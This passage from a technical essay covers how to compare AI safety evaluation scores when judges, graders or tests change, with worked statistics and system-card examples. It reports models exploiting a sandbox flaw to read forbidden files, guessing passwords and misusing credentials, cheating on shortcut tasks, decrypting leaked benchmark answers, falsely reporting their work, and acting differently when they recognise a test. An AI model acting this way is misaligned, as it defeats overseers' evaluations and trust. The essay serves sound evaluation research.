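| Both systems' records and both evaluators | Score everything with both | The records represent how each system behaves |
| The old records and the new evaluator, but little time or money | Rescore a sample | The sample represents the other records |
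| Old scores, plus items or systems that both instruments have scored | Convert by a formula | The same conversion holds for the baseline |
| A judge's rates, plus some human labels | Correct for the judge's errors | The judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled responses |

### Scoring both systems with both evaluators

Two cells of the earlier two-by-two table are usually filled already, since the old judge scored the baseline last year and the new judge has just scored the candidate. To fill the other two, the developer runs the new judge on the baseline's stored records and the old judge on the candidate's. With 1,000 records per system, that takes 2,000 judgements. Rerunning the old judge on the baseline takes another 1,000 and is usually worth doing, because a hosted judge may have changed since last year while keeping the same name. The developer should also hide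 the systems' names from the judge and shuffle the records, as Campbell and Stanley advised for essays.

If both systems attempted the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task. Suppose the old judge flags the baseline on 80 of 1,000 tasks and the candidate on 110, including 50 tasks on which it flags both. It then flags only the baseline on 30 tasks and only the candidate on 60. The candidate's rate is 3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the systems had attempted different tasks, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, therefore advises testers to keep each task's two results paired whenever they calculate uncertainty.

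Individual verdicts also show where the judges disagree, so the developer can have people read a sample of those records. In the earlier invented example, where the new judge passes harmful responses that carry a warning, readers would probably notice the warnings after a few records. The developer could then decide whether a warning makes such a response acceptable, and publish that decision with the scores. If the judges rank the two systems in opposite orders, as the two versions of VLA-Arena's evaluator did, the developer shouldn't publish a single ranking until people have settled which verdicts are right.

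### Rescoring a sample

If the old judge is no longer available, a developer can still make a sound comparison by scoring both systems' records with the new judge. The size of the drift remains unknown, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

Rescoring everything may cost too much if the records are long or the new evaluator is a panel of people. A random sample is the next best thing, and the old verdicts can make it more efficient. Suppose the store holds 10,000 baseline records, of which the old judge flagged 800 and passed 9,200. The developer draws 400 at random from each group. The new judge flags 300 of the 400 that the old judge flagged (75%) and 8 of the 400 that it passed (2%). The estimated rate for the whole store is

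0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

The standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with almost 1 point for 800 records drawn without regard to the old verdicts. Most of the 0.7-point error comes from the passed records, because each one in the sample represents 23 in the store. A developer who rescored only the flagged records would have arrived at 6%.

Zhang and Yang compared two ways to predict which 30% of proposals the new Qwen judge would rank highest without having it score them all. A conversion formula fitted to the anchors raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.83. Making 80 to 150 calls to the new judge and filling in the rest with a statistical model raised it to between 0.90 and 0.94. But the formula's selection was slightly better according to the human reviewers' ratings, so matching the new judge's choices more closely did not produce a better selection.

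### Equating

If the baseline's records are gone and nobody can run it again, only the old scores remain. Examination boards face this problem regularly, because last year's pupils don't sit this year's paper. *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (Kolen, 2025) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 between two years that used different versions. The averages alone can't show why, as was also the case with NAEP in 1986.

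Equating is the process of finding which scores on two versions of a test mean the same thing. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they are equally far from their averages, measured in standard deviations:

y = m(new) + [s(new) ÷ s(old)] × [x − m(old)].

Here x is an old score, y is its equivalent on the new version, and m and s are the averages and standard deviations of the scores when the same group, or comparable groups, take both versions. For two judges, a set of anchors that both have scored can serve as the group. Suppose the old judge's risk scores for the anchors average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new judge's average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. An old score of 6 then converts to 5 + (2 ÷ 1.5) × 2 ≈ 7.7. A developer who kept the cut-off at 6 after changing judges would apply a much stricter standard.

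When the groups taking two versions of an exam differ in ability, examination boards put some of the same questions in both. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, tested 69 ways of using such questions on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping versions, used the results of everyone who had taken it to work out the correct conversion between the versions' scores, and checked how close each method came to it using only part of the data. Many methods did about equally well, but some options, including leaving the scores unconverted, consistently did worse than at least one other method.

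The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, states that these methods assume the shared questions account for all the differences in ability between the groups. The equivalent assumption for judges is that they differ on the baseline's responses in the same way as on the anchors.

Zhang and Yang tested this by fitting a straight line to 24 anchors and using it to convert the old judge's scores for other proposals. For Qwen, the conversion moved the old judge's average slightly farther from the new judge's. For Gemma, it left a gap more than 13 times as large as the original, partly because the old Gemma judge had scored all the anchors within a two-point range, too narrow to determine the slope of a line. Lines fitted to 40 or more proposals from the pool itself typically removed over three-quarters of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, even 80 proposals were usually not enough.

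AI testers can also link two versions of a test by running the same models on both, instead of including the same questions in both. Few pupils could sit every version of an exam, but a model can, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as the common examinees. The difficulty is finding enough models with results on both versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Seven models had results under both. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating their new results to their old ones had a slope of 1.21, so a doubling under the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase under the new one. Old results therefore can't be converted to the new version by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

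With seven models, the confidence interval for the slope ran from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of one would take about 23 to 31 shared models. Choosing models with widely spread old scores could reduce that number, but a developer with four or five earlier models can't check a conversion this precisely.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

With human labels, a developer can convert both years' rates into estimates of what people would have found. This requires two figures for each judge. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The judge's reported rate combines the harmful responses it catches with the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

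observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Suppose that 10% of responses are harmful from both the baseline and the candidate, and that the developer changes judges in between:

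| | Old judge on baseline | New judge on candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reported rate | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 10% |

Without the correction, the candidate would look 1.5 points more harmful only because the new judge catches more.

The human-labelled examples don't need to contain the same proportion of harmful responses as the test. A developer can fill half the set with harmful responses, even if the tested system rarely produces any, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that several other corrections do require the proportions to match.

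The correction adds uncertainty because the developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. With 1,000 test responses and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the old judge's corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, since nine-tenths of the responses are harmless and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of them. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, the developer would label about three harmless examples for every harmful one in this case.

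If people graded 200 randomly chosen responses without a judge, the standard error would also be about 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using votes from Chatbot Arena, and none of seven judges gave a more precise result than using the labels for direct human grading. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise result on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction has a practical advantage. As Fiedler notes, a new judge can score the existing labelled examples, so nobody has to label them again.

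### When the candidate's harm is harder to spot

Labels from one system are safe to reuse for another only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. Suppose the developer found that the judge catches 80% of the baseline's harmful responses, but it catches only 60% of the candidate's, which are subtler. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses from each system. If 10% of each system's responses are harmful, the judge flags 9.8% of the baseline's responses and 7.8% of the candidate's. Correcting both rates with the baseline's sensitivity of 80% gives 10% and 7.4%.

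The correction has therefore increased a false improvement from 2.0 points to 2.6, because the formula divides every error by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.78 here and smaller for worse judges. The correction could also hide a real deterioration. If the candidate were harmful 12% of the time, its corrected rate would be 8.9%, so it would still look safer than the baseline.

Fiedler found a far larger error with real models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but when Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma 3 appeared 12.7 points less accurate. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models widened this apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma 3's answers, where sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on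 Qwen 2.5's.

Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting how much they differ. Even when the difference is small, applying a shared correction to both models can mislead. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost identical true accuracy, and the measured error rates were compatible with the judge being equally good on both. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind, by 8.9 points.

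Researchers sometimes reuse a judge's error rates on data where they cannot check them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on labelled pairs that included at least one AI review. The paper applied the same figures to pairs of human reviews and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

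The safer course is to have people label a random sample of the candidate's own responses. Fiedler's best-performing method, PPI++, starts from those labels and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all responses − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find 11% of 300 sampled responses harmful, while the judge flags 7% of the same 300 and 8% of all 5,000. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer harmful responses than the full set, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 12%. λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the human rate, 11%. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

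### Watching for a change in the judge

All of these methods require the developer to know that the judge has changed. With a hosted judge, the first sign may be a fall in the tested system's scores. Li's monitor, published in June 2026, is designed to tell the two causes apart while a product is in use:

1. Before monitoring starts, people rate a fixed set of 200 anchors and the current judge scores them all. The software stores the average gap between the judge and the people.
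2. As new responses come in, the judge scores some of them. A main alarm goes off if quality seems to have fallen.
3. After every fifth new response, the software picks an anchor at random, has the current judge rescore it, and compares the gap with the stored average.
4. The software accumulates these comparisons as evidence that the judge has changed. A second alarm goes off when the evidence passes a threshold.
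5. If the main alarm goes off first, the software waits for a set number of further responses, the guard window, before it blames the system.

The verdict is "none" if neither alarm goes off. It is "system" if the main alarm goes off and the guard window ends without an anchor alarm, and "judge" in all other cases. A decline in the product can't affect the anchors, because the anchors and their human ratings never change.

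The evidence in step 4 builds up like a gambler's winnings. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each rescoring, that the judge has become harsher. Let q be the stored average gap and g the new gap, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient. Li's main dataset has ratings for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten gamblers, and the alarm goes off when any of them reaches $100.

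If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the gamblers' expected gain is zero. If the judge starts giving scores 0.12 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, the conversion halves the drop, so g falls by 0.06. With λ = 1 and no noise, the first gambler's money then grows by 6% per anchor and passes $100 after 80 anchors, or 400 new responses.

A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $100 and leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit holds however long the game lasts, so a developer can check the total after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%. With ten gamblers, the risk of at least one false alarm is at most 10%.

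An ordinary statistical test controls the risk of a false alarm when it is run once, at a time fixed in advance. Repeating the test after every observation adds another chance of a false alarm each time. Li ran a standard z-test after every observation, at the 5% level, on streams of responses in which nothing changed. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams, compared with 3% for the betting method.

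### What the monitor caught and missed

Li simulated 60 streams of 1,200 responses and switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the 300th response. The monitor detected the version change in all 60 streams, with a median delay of about 500 responses. On a second dataset of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 streams. The simulations all used the same version change, so they don't show how the monitor would handle other updates. The new version was also more lenient overall, and the main alarm reacts only to falling scores, so this change was unlikely to cause a false alarm about the system.

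The strict prompt described earlier was a harder test because it lowered scores and could set off the main alarm. With a guard window of 300 responses, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 streams and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other 10. With a window of 50, it made that error in 29 streams. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the monitor was right in all 120 streams with the 300-response window.

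In half of these streams the product got worse too, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The product may therefore have got worse even when the verdict is "judge". The verdict means only that the team shouldn't trust the main alarm until they have dealt with the judge.

The monitor needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 responses, it caught only 4 of the 60 version changes. The larger set makes monitoring more expensive, but the whole arrangement still cost about 64% as much as running the main judge on every response.

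The anchor alarm also can't detect drift that the anchors don't cover. If an update makes the judge pass harmful responses that carry a warning, and no anchor contains such a response, the alarm won't go off. Li pools the anchors across topics, so a change that affects only questions about code, for example, may barely move the average. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. The new Gemma judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and this change might have gone unnoticed on a balanced set of anchors.

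The human ratings can also become outdated. If people's standards have changed since they rated the anchors, an update that brings the judge closer to current standards will look like a fault. Li recommends having people relabel the anchors periodically and then restarting the comparison from a new average.

### How to choose anchors

A safety anchor set should cover every kind of harm in the test, with clearly harmful, clearly harmless and borderline examples of each. It should also include kinds of responses that have misled judges before, such as harmful ones that open with an apology. Verdicts on the borderline examples are the most likely to change when a judge becomes slightly stricter, but people also disagree most about these examples, so they need several human raters.

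To find informative test items, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Items that every model nearly always passes, or nearly always fails, can't separate the models. But if a future model is much better or worse than the whole panel, the set may contain few items near its level.

The same principle applies when the anchor is a model. Some benchmarks have a judge compare every model's answers with a single reference model's. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as the reference on a benchmark of 750 prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat all the others on about 500 of the prompts, so those comparisons gave almost no information about how the others ranked. Mid-ranked models worked better,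 and the choice of reference model mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

An anchor set that includes enough examples of rare harms will over-represent them, and weights can correct for this. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) selects a small set of questions to stand in for a whole benchmark, and weights each one by the number of questions in its group divided by the number selected from that group. If a safety test has 600 items on fraud and 60 on self-harm, and the tester picks 20 anchors from each, every fraud anchor gets a weight of 30 and every self-harm anchor a weight of 3.

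That paper also favours questions on which each model family does about as well as its overall ability predicts. It scores each developer's models on questions chosen without that developer's results. A safety team can apply the same principle by settling its anchors and rubric before it sees the candidate model's scores.

The amount of evidence for each anchor can also vary. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchors with more responses and removes those with unstable estimates.

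### Why chains of links lose accuracy

A developer that changes its judge every year may convert scores from the first judge to the second, from the second to the third, and so on. Each conversion has some error. If the errors are independent, their squares add up. With a standard error of 1 point per link, the error over four links is

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 points.

If the errors all favoured the newer system, as they can when judge and system change together, the total would be 4 points.

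Testing programmes have seen errors build up. *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* (Guo, 2010) showed that the total can become large enough to matter beside the ordinary measurement error in a person's score. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) examined 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Score conversions that relied on a single link each time moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. The paper describes this as a random walk, in which each small error adds to the earlier ones, and proposes linking each new version to several earlier versions to slow the drift.

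AI developers can often avoid the chain. If the first baseline's records still exist, this year's judge can score them directly. Even if the old records differed so much from today's that this direct link had a standard error of 1.5 points, it would be more accurate than a chain of four links with standard errors of 1 point each. If only converted scores are available, developers can reduce the error by scoring the same anchors with every judge. The average change from the first judge to the second, plus the average change from the second to the third, then equals the direct change from the first to the third, so additional sampling error doesn't build up with each link as it does when each link uses new anchors.

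A chain can look plausible and still be wrong, so it needs checking. One check is circular equating, in which the chain ends at the test where it began and every score should come back unchanged. Gafni and Melamed used it to estimate equating error in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*. A developer could convert scores from judge A to judge B, then to judge C and back to A. Each link needs different anchors, because if the links shared anchors, the average changes would cancel automatically, even if they were wrong for other responses. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) describes other checks, such as comparing two parallel chains or giving people an old version of the test again.

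Wiberg argues in *Linkage plans with IRT observed-score equating* that the choice of which versions to link affects how stable and fair the scores are. A sensible plan for an AI developer is to have each new judge score the records of both the previous release and the first baseline. Suppose the chain of yearly comparisons implies that harmful responses have fallen by 4 points since the first baseline, while the direct comparison shows a fall of 1 point. If their combined standard error is about 1 point, the 3-point difference is too large to dismiss as chance, and the developer should find the faulty link before publishing either figure.

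## Whether to freeze or update a safety test

Freezing a safety test means keeping its tasks, tools, judge and rubric the same from one release to the next, which leaves developers with no versions to link. The rule that came out of the NAEP affair, not to change the measure when measuring change, supports freezing. But Anthropic writes in its guidance on safety evaluations that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". If the test is bad, even a perfectly fair comparison is not a good reason to call a model safer.

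### The case for freezing

The argument for freezing assumes that a difference between two scores has a clear meaning only if the same instrument produced both. That is correct, but the instrument doesn't have to stay the same from year to year. A developer who adopts a new test this year can run last year's model on it and compare the two models. The premise therefore favours freezing only when the old model is gone or too expensive to run again.

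The next premise is that every revision adds an unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model released with two levels of safeguards) contains a small example. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner fixed the flaw before Opus 5 took the test, so nobody knows whether Opus 5 would have done the same.

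The partner could hardly have left the hole in the sandbox open, but it could still search its earlier results, and it found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Running Opus 5 in an unrepaired copy of the sandbox, inside a stronger one, would fill the remaining gap. Testers can usually measure the effect of a revision by running the same systems on both versions. A defect left in a frozen test, like VLA-Arena's faulty fall check, distorts every comparison until somebody removes it.

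Revising a test also lets developers choose a version that makes the new model look better, even when they act in good faith. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's next model through a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model seemed almost unbelievably honest. When peralice skimmed the few runs the grader had marked as cheating, the grader looked buggy. On closer reading, the grader was right, because the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A hastier tester would have changed a working grader and raised the model's score.

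This is the best of the three premises, but freezing a test only partly addresses it. A developer with fifty frozen tests can still choose which ten to publish. Leaving a known defect in place is also a choice, and it helps whichever system the defect favours. Setting the rules before the results arrive limits these choices, whether the test is frozen or updated.

### The case for updating

Old tests saturate, meaning nearly every system scores at the same end of the scale. Anthropic tests whether a "helpful-only" variant of a model, which has no safeguards, can run an online influence campaign by itself. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic called this test "updated" and reported that the variant was well below the capability needed. The helpful-only variant of the later Mythos 5.1 scored within the range tied to a warning threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the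 result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

A saturated test can still detect a decline, but not an improvement. If every recent model has passed all 1,000 episodes, the newest model's true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and a failure rate of 2% next year would be clear evidence that something had got worse. The old test is worth keeping to detect declines, as long as nobody presents another result with no failures as progress.

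A stronger model can expose defects in a test that nobody has changed. Some of the computer-use environments in which Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, which rewarded guessing one. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such hacks or made them possible. Anthropic had checked the environments with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the loopholes. These were training environments, but a safety test can fail in the same way when a stronger model finds a loophole that earlier models could not. Someone who favors freezing the test could reply that this justifies repairing only the faulty tasks and rerunning both systems on them.

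A fixed set of tasks can also miss a harm altogether. Anthropic uses an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model uses or searches for credentials it should not have. On a fixed set of environments, all old enough to have been used in training the earliest models compared, the classifier flagged less than 0.01% of each model's episodes and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across all of Mythos 5.1's training episodes, including those in newer environments, it flagged 0.43%. This figure does not show a rise over earlier models, because they never encountered some of the newer environments.

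Finally, test answers can leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test in which models must find obscure facts on the web. Its answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub pages, and in some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes filtering details of specific evaluations out of training data, but says the case for this so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering also would not stop a model with web access from finding the answers during the test, as Opus 4.6 did. Keeping the tasks private works better, but then outsiders cannot check them.

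### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the longer a test stays in use, the more chances models have to become familiar with it. Such recognition is now common. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark remarked that it was being tested at a higher rate than any other model Apollo Research, a safety lab, had tested. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". Anthropic reported in its system card for Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour were modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

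Larger effects have appeared since. In one environment where models tend to cheat, peralice added a single line at the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut was:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheats less in both columns, so there is a real improvement, but it is 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. A developer whose frozen test contained such a line would report twice the improvement, even with the same tasks and grader on both sides of the comparison. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The left column may also understate cheating in real use, if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognises the environment without being told.

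A model that recognizes a test can look less safe than it does in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do, and compared its success in tests with its success in comparable situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

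Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed their success substantially, in opposite directions for the right objective and a wrong one. This may explain why peralice's line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentions behaviour as well as a benchmark, but a difference between the models would explain it equally well.

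A candidate release can score better than its predecessor just by guessing the purpose of the test more accurately. A new test helps only until models recognise it too, which may happen from the first day if it resembles older tests. Measuring the effect is more useful. Testers can run both systems with and without a cue, as peralice did, or compare test results with real use, which OpenAI has begun to track.

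### A frozen judge that misses the change

Freezing also assumes that an unchanged judge will notice when the candidate's behaviour changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this in August with seven judges in four subject areas. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The study made small edits to the claims and measured two things:

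- invariance, the share of edits that leave the correct verdict alone after which the judge also keeps its verdict;
- sensitivity, the share of edits that change the correct verdict after which the judge changes its own.

A good judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that answers "safe" to everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, and it would pass any check that tests only for stable scores. Chen and colleagues prove that neither figure limits the other, so no amount of evidence that a judge is stable can show whether it is sensitive.

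Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict, because a model might have shared the judges' blind spots. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers applied the cut-off themselves, which let them compare all seven judges at similar levels of invariance. The judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered (a sensitivity of 0.319). Their verdicts also changed after 5.5% of the edits that didn't matter (an invariance of 0.945), so they may have caught a few of the others by luck.

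The judges caught edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more emphatic. For example, if the original claim was that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin, the first kind of edit might extend it to all basins, and the second might say that the method consistently improves forecasts. Sensitivity was 0.121 higher for the widening edits, and it was higher for all seven judges.

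Safety answers can get worse in much the same way. Last year's model might say that a dose is probably fine for adults who take no other medicines, and this year's might say that it is fine. If the new model turned 60 of 1,000 harmless answers into harmful ones and a judge missed two-thirds of those changes, the measured rate of harmful answers would rise by 2 percentage points instead of 6. Nobody has shown that judges miss harmful changes this often. The study covers overstated scientific claims, and its small edits are hard to detect.

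Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with existing labels, but that check can miss the problem. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features of the answers, such as length. On pairs of answers from five public collections, the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of these collections, RewardBench, the designers had tried to stop judges from favouring long answers by ensuring the preferred answer was never the longer one. The shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs.

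An anchor set has the same weakness if the tester uses it only to check that scores don't change. A better set would include matched pairs, such as a transcript in which the assistant asks before deleting files and an almost identical one in which it deletes them first. A judge that gives both the same verdict is unfit for the test, however consistent its scores are. If a new judge can tell them apart, its scores on the anchors will differ from the old judge's, and a developer who treats every such change as a fault would reject the better judge.

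### Keeping the old test and adding a new one

Neither argument requires a developer to use only one test. A developer can keep an old reference test and its evaluator, add new tests beside them, run some earlier systems on the new tests, and report newly found failures separately from change over time. This combined policy extends the approach of Gong and colleagues, who place a fixed reference evaluator outside a self-improvement loop. They also hold that any change to an evaluator has to be tracked as part of the system's configuration.

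Take the office assistant again, with an old test for leaks by email and a new one for supplier lists copied to a public folder. The figures are invented:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 8% | 12% |
| This year's model | 5% | 14% |

The developer can report that leaks by email fell by 3 points and leaks through public folders rose by 2. It can report the 12% separately, as a fault that last year's model already had but nobody had checked for.

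Suppose instead that the developer merges the two tests in equal parts and runs only the new model, which scores 9.5%. Last year's model would have scored 10% on the merged test, but last year's published score was 8%, so the new model looks worse.

Anthropic avoided this kind of mistake with the login screens. After finding the fault in its training environments, it built a new test for the behaviour and ran it on Mythos 5.1 and all its other production models. Every model tried to obtain credentials in every task. Had Anthropic tested only Mythos 5.1, the result could have looked like a new fault in that model.

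The policy requires a lot of testing. With 1,000 episodes per test, replacing the old test requires 1,000 episodes for each new model, while keeping both tests and running two earlier models on the new one requires 4,000. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios, takes about 4,100 sessions per model. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with three earlier models therefore takes about 16,400 sessions, three-quarters of them on models that are already released. The old judge and its software also have to keep working.

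New tests are often built from the newest model's failures, which makes the comparison unfair even if every model takes the same test. Suppose a candidate model and a baseline each fail 50 of 1,000 possible tasks, and only 5 of those tasks are the same. A test made from the candidate's 50 failures gives the candidate a failure rate of 100% and the baseline 10%, though the two are equally safe. After the developer trains on those failures, the next model will seem greatly improved. Developers can avoid this problem by drawing the new tasks from several models' failures or from a source unrelated to any of them.

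The policy also doubles the number of headline figures, so the developer should name the main one before seeing the results. Otherwise it can report whichever test looks better each year. Running every model under the same conditions doesn't help with recognition either, since both columns of the cheating table came from identical conditions. And if each new test overlaps only with the one before it, the long-run trend has to be pieced together from successive comparisons, whose errors accumulate.

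### What system cards rerun

The system card for Mythos 5.1 shows how one developer handles all this, and the practice differs from test to test:

| Test | What changed | What happened to earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Anthropic added scenarios and measures about escaping a sandbox | They have scores on the new measures too |
| SHADE-Arena (secretly completing a harmful side task) | A newer model with a new prompt acts as the monitor | Anthropic ran every model with every attack prompt |
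| False reports about the model's own work | Each model trained on a different mix of environments | One judge graded all of them, and the card also gives rates on shared environments |
| Credential misuse | Newer environments joined the mix | The card compares them only on the old, fixed set |
| Partner's sandbox test | The partner fixed the flaw | Opus 5 ran only after the fix |

The first three rows come close to following the combined policy. In shared environments, for example, the classifier flagged false reports in 0.59% of Opus 4.6's episodes and 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's, so the improvement does not come from easier training tasks. The SHADE-Arena comparison is fair within the card, but readers can't compare its figures with those in older cards because the monitor is new.

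The same is true of the audit. Mythos 5 judged every transcript for this card, including its own. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that until then Anthropic had always used a variant of the previous frontier model as the judge, to avoid self-grading. For Mythos Preview it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and the two showed consistent trends. Anthropic says the audit's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on the mix of scenarios. A reader who wants a trend should therefore take all the figures from one card.

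The next change of judge may introduce a small drift. Anthropic asked its models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that Claude had produced the transcript, the first clear bias of this kind since Opus 4.7. If Mythos 5.1 becomes the judge and can recognise transcripts from Claude models, all the Claude models in a card would gain about equally, but a comparison with the previous card would show a slight false improvement.

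A developer can also misdescribe its own graders. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which had described a change in the grading of BenchCAD, a design benchmark. The published scores came from runs that didn't use the change, and readers could not have discovered this from the scores. Elsewhere, Anthropic is careful to mention changes that could affect its results. For example, it notes that Fable 5.1 seems more likely to distort users' wishes when instructing other agents, but that this may come from changes in the company's own instructions and safeguards.

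METR also reran earlier models when it revised the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates. Seven models have results under both versions, so an analyst can plot a trend from their new figures without converting the old ones. Earlier models that METR did not rerun belong on a separate line.

### The four figures for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic measured the share of audit transcripts in which a model's recognition that it was being tested shaped a choice it made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If Anthropic had copied the older models' figures from older system cards, the rise could be due to changes in the test or grader rather than in the models.

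Anthropic most likely scored Mythos 5.1 again with the newer procedure rather than copying the earlier results. All four figures come from a single procedure, according to cheema, but the card for Mythos 5.1 used a different one. For that card, an investigator looked mostly at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, many from an early version of the model, and Anthropic sorted the findings into patterns and rated them on a five-point scale. That analysis could not have produced a figure of 35% for audit transcripts.

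Even so, one part of the instrument may differ between the models. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the investigator relied on a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Models differ in how they represent things internally, so such a tool normally has to be trained for each one. If the tool for Mythos 5.2 is better at detecting thoughts about testing, the measured rate will rise even if the model has such thoughts no more often than Mythos 5.1 did. The developer can't avoid this coupled change by freezing anything. To check for it, the developer could tell each model that it is being tested, in a set of otherwise ordinary transcripts, and count how often the model's tool detects this.

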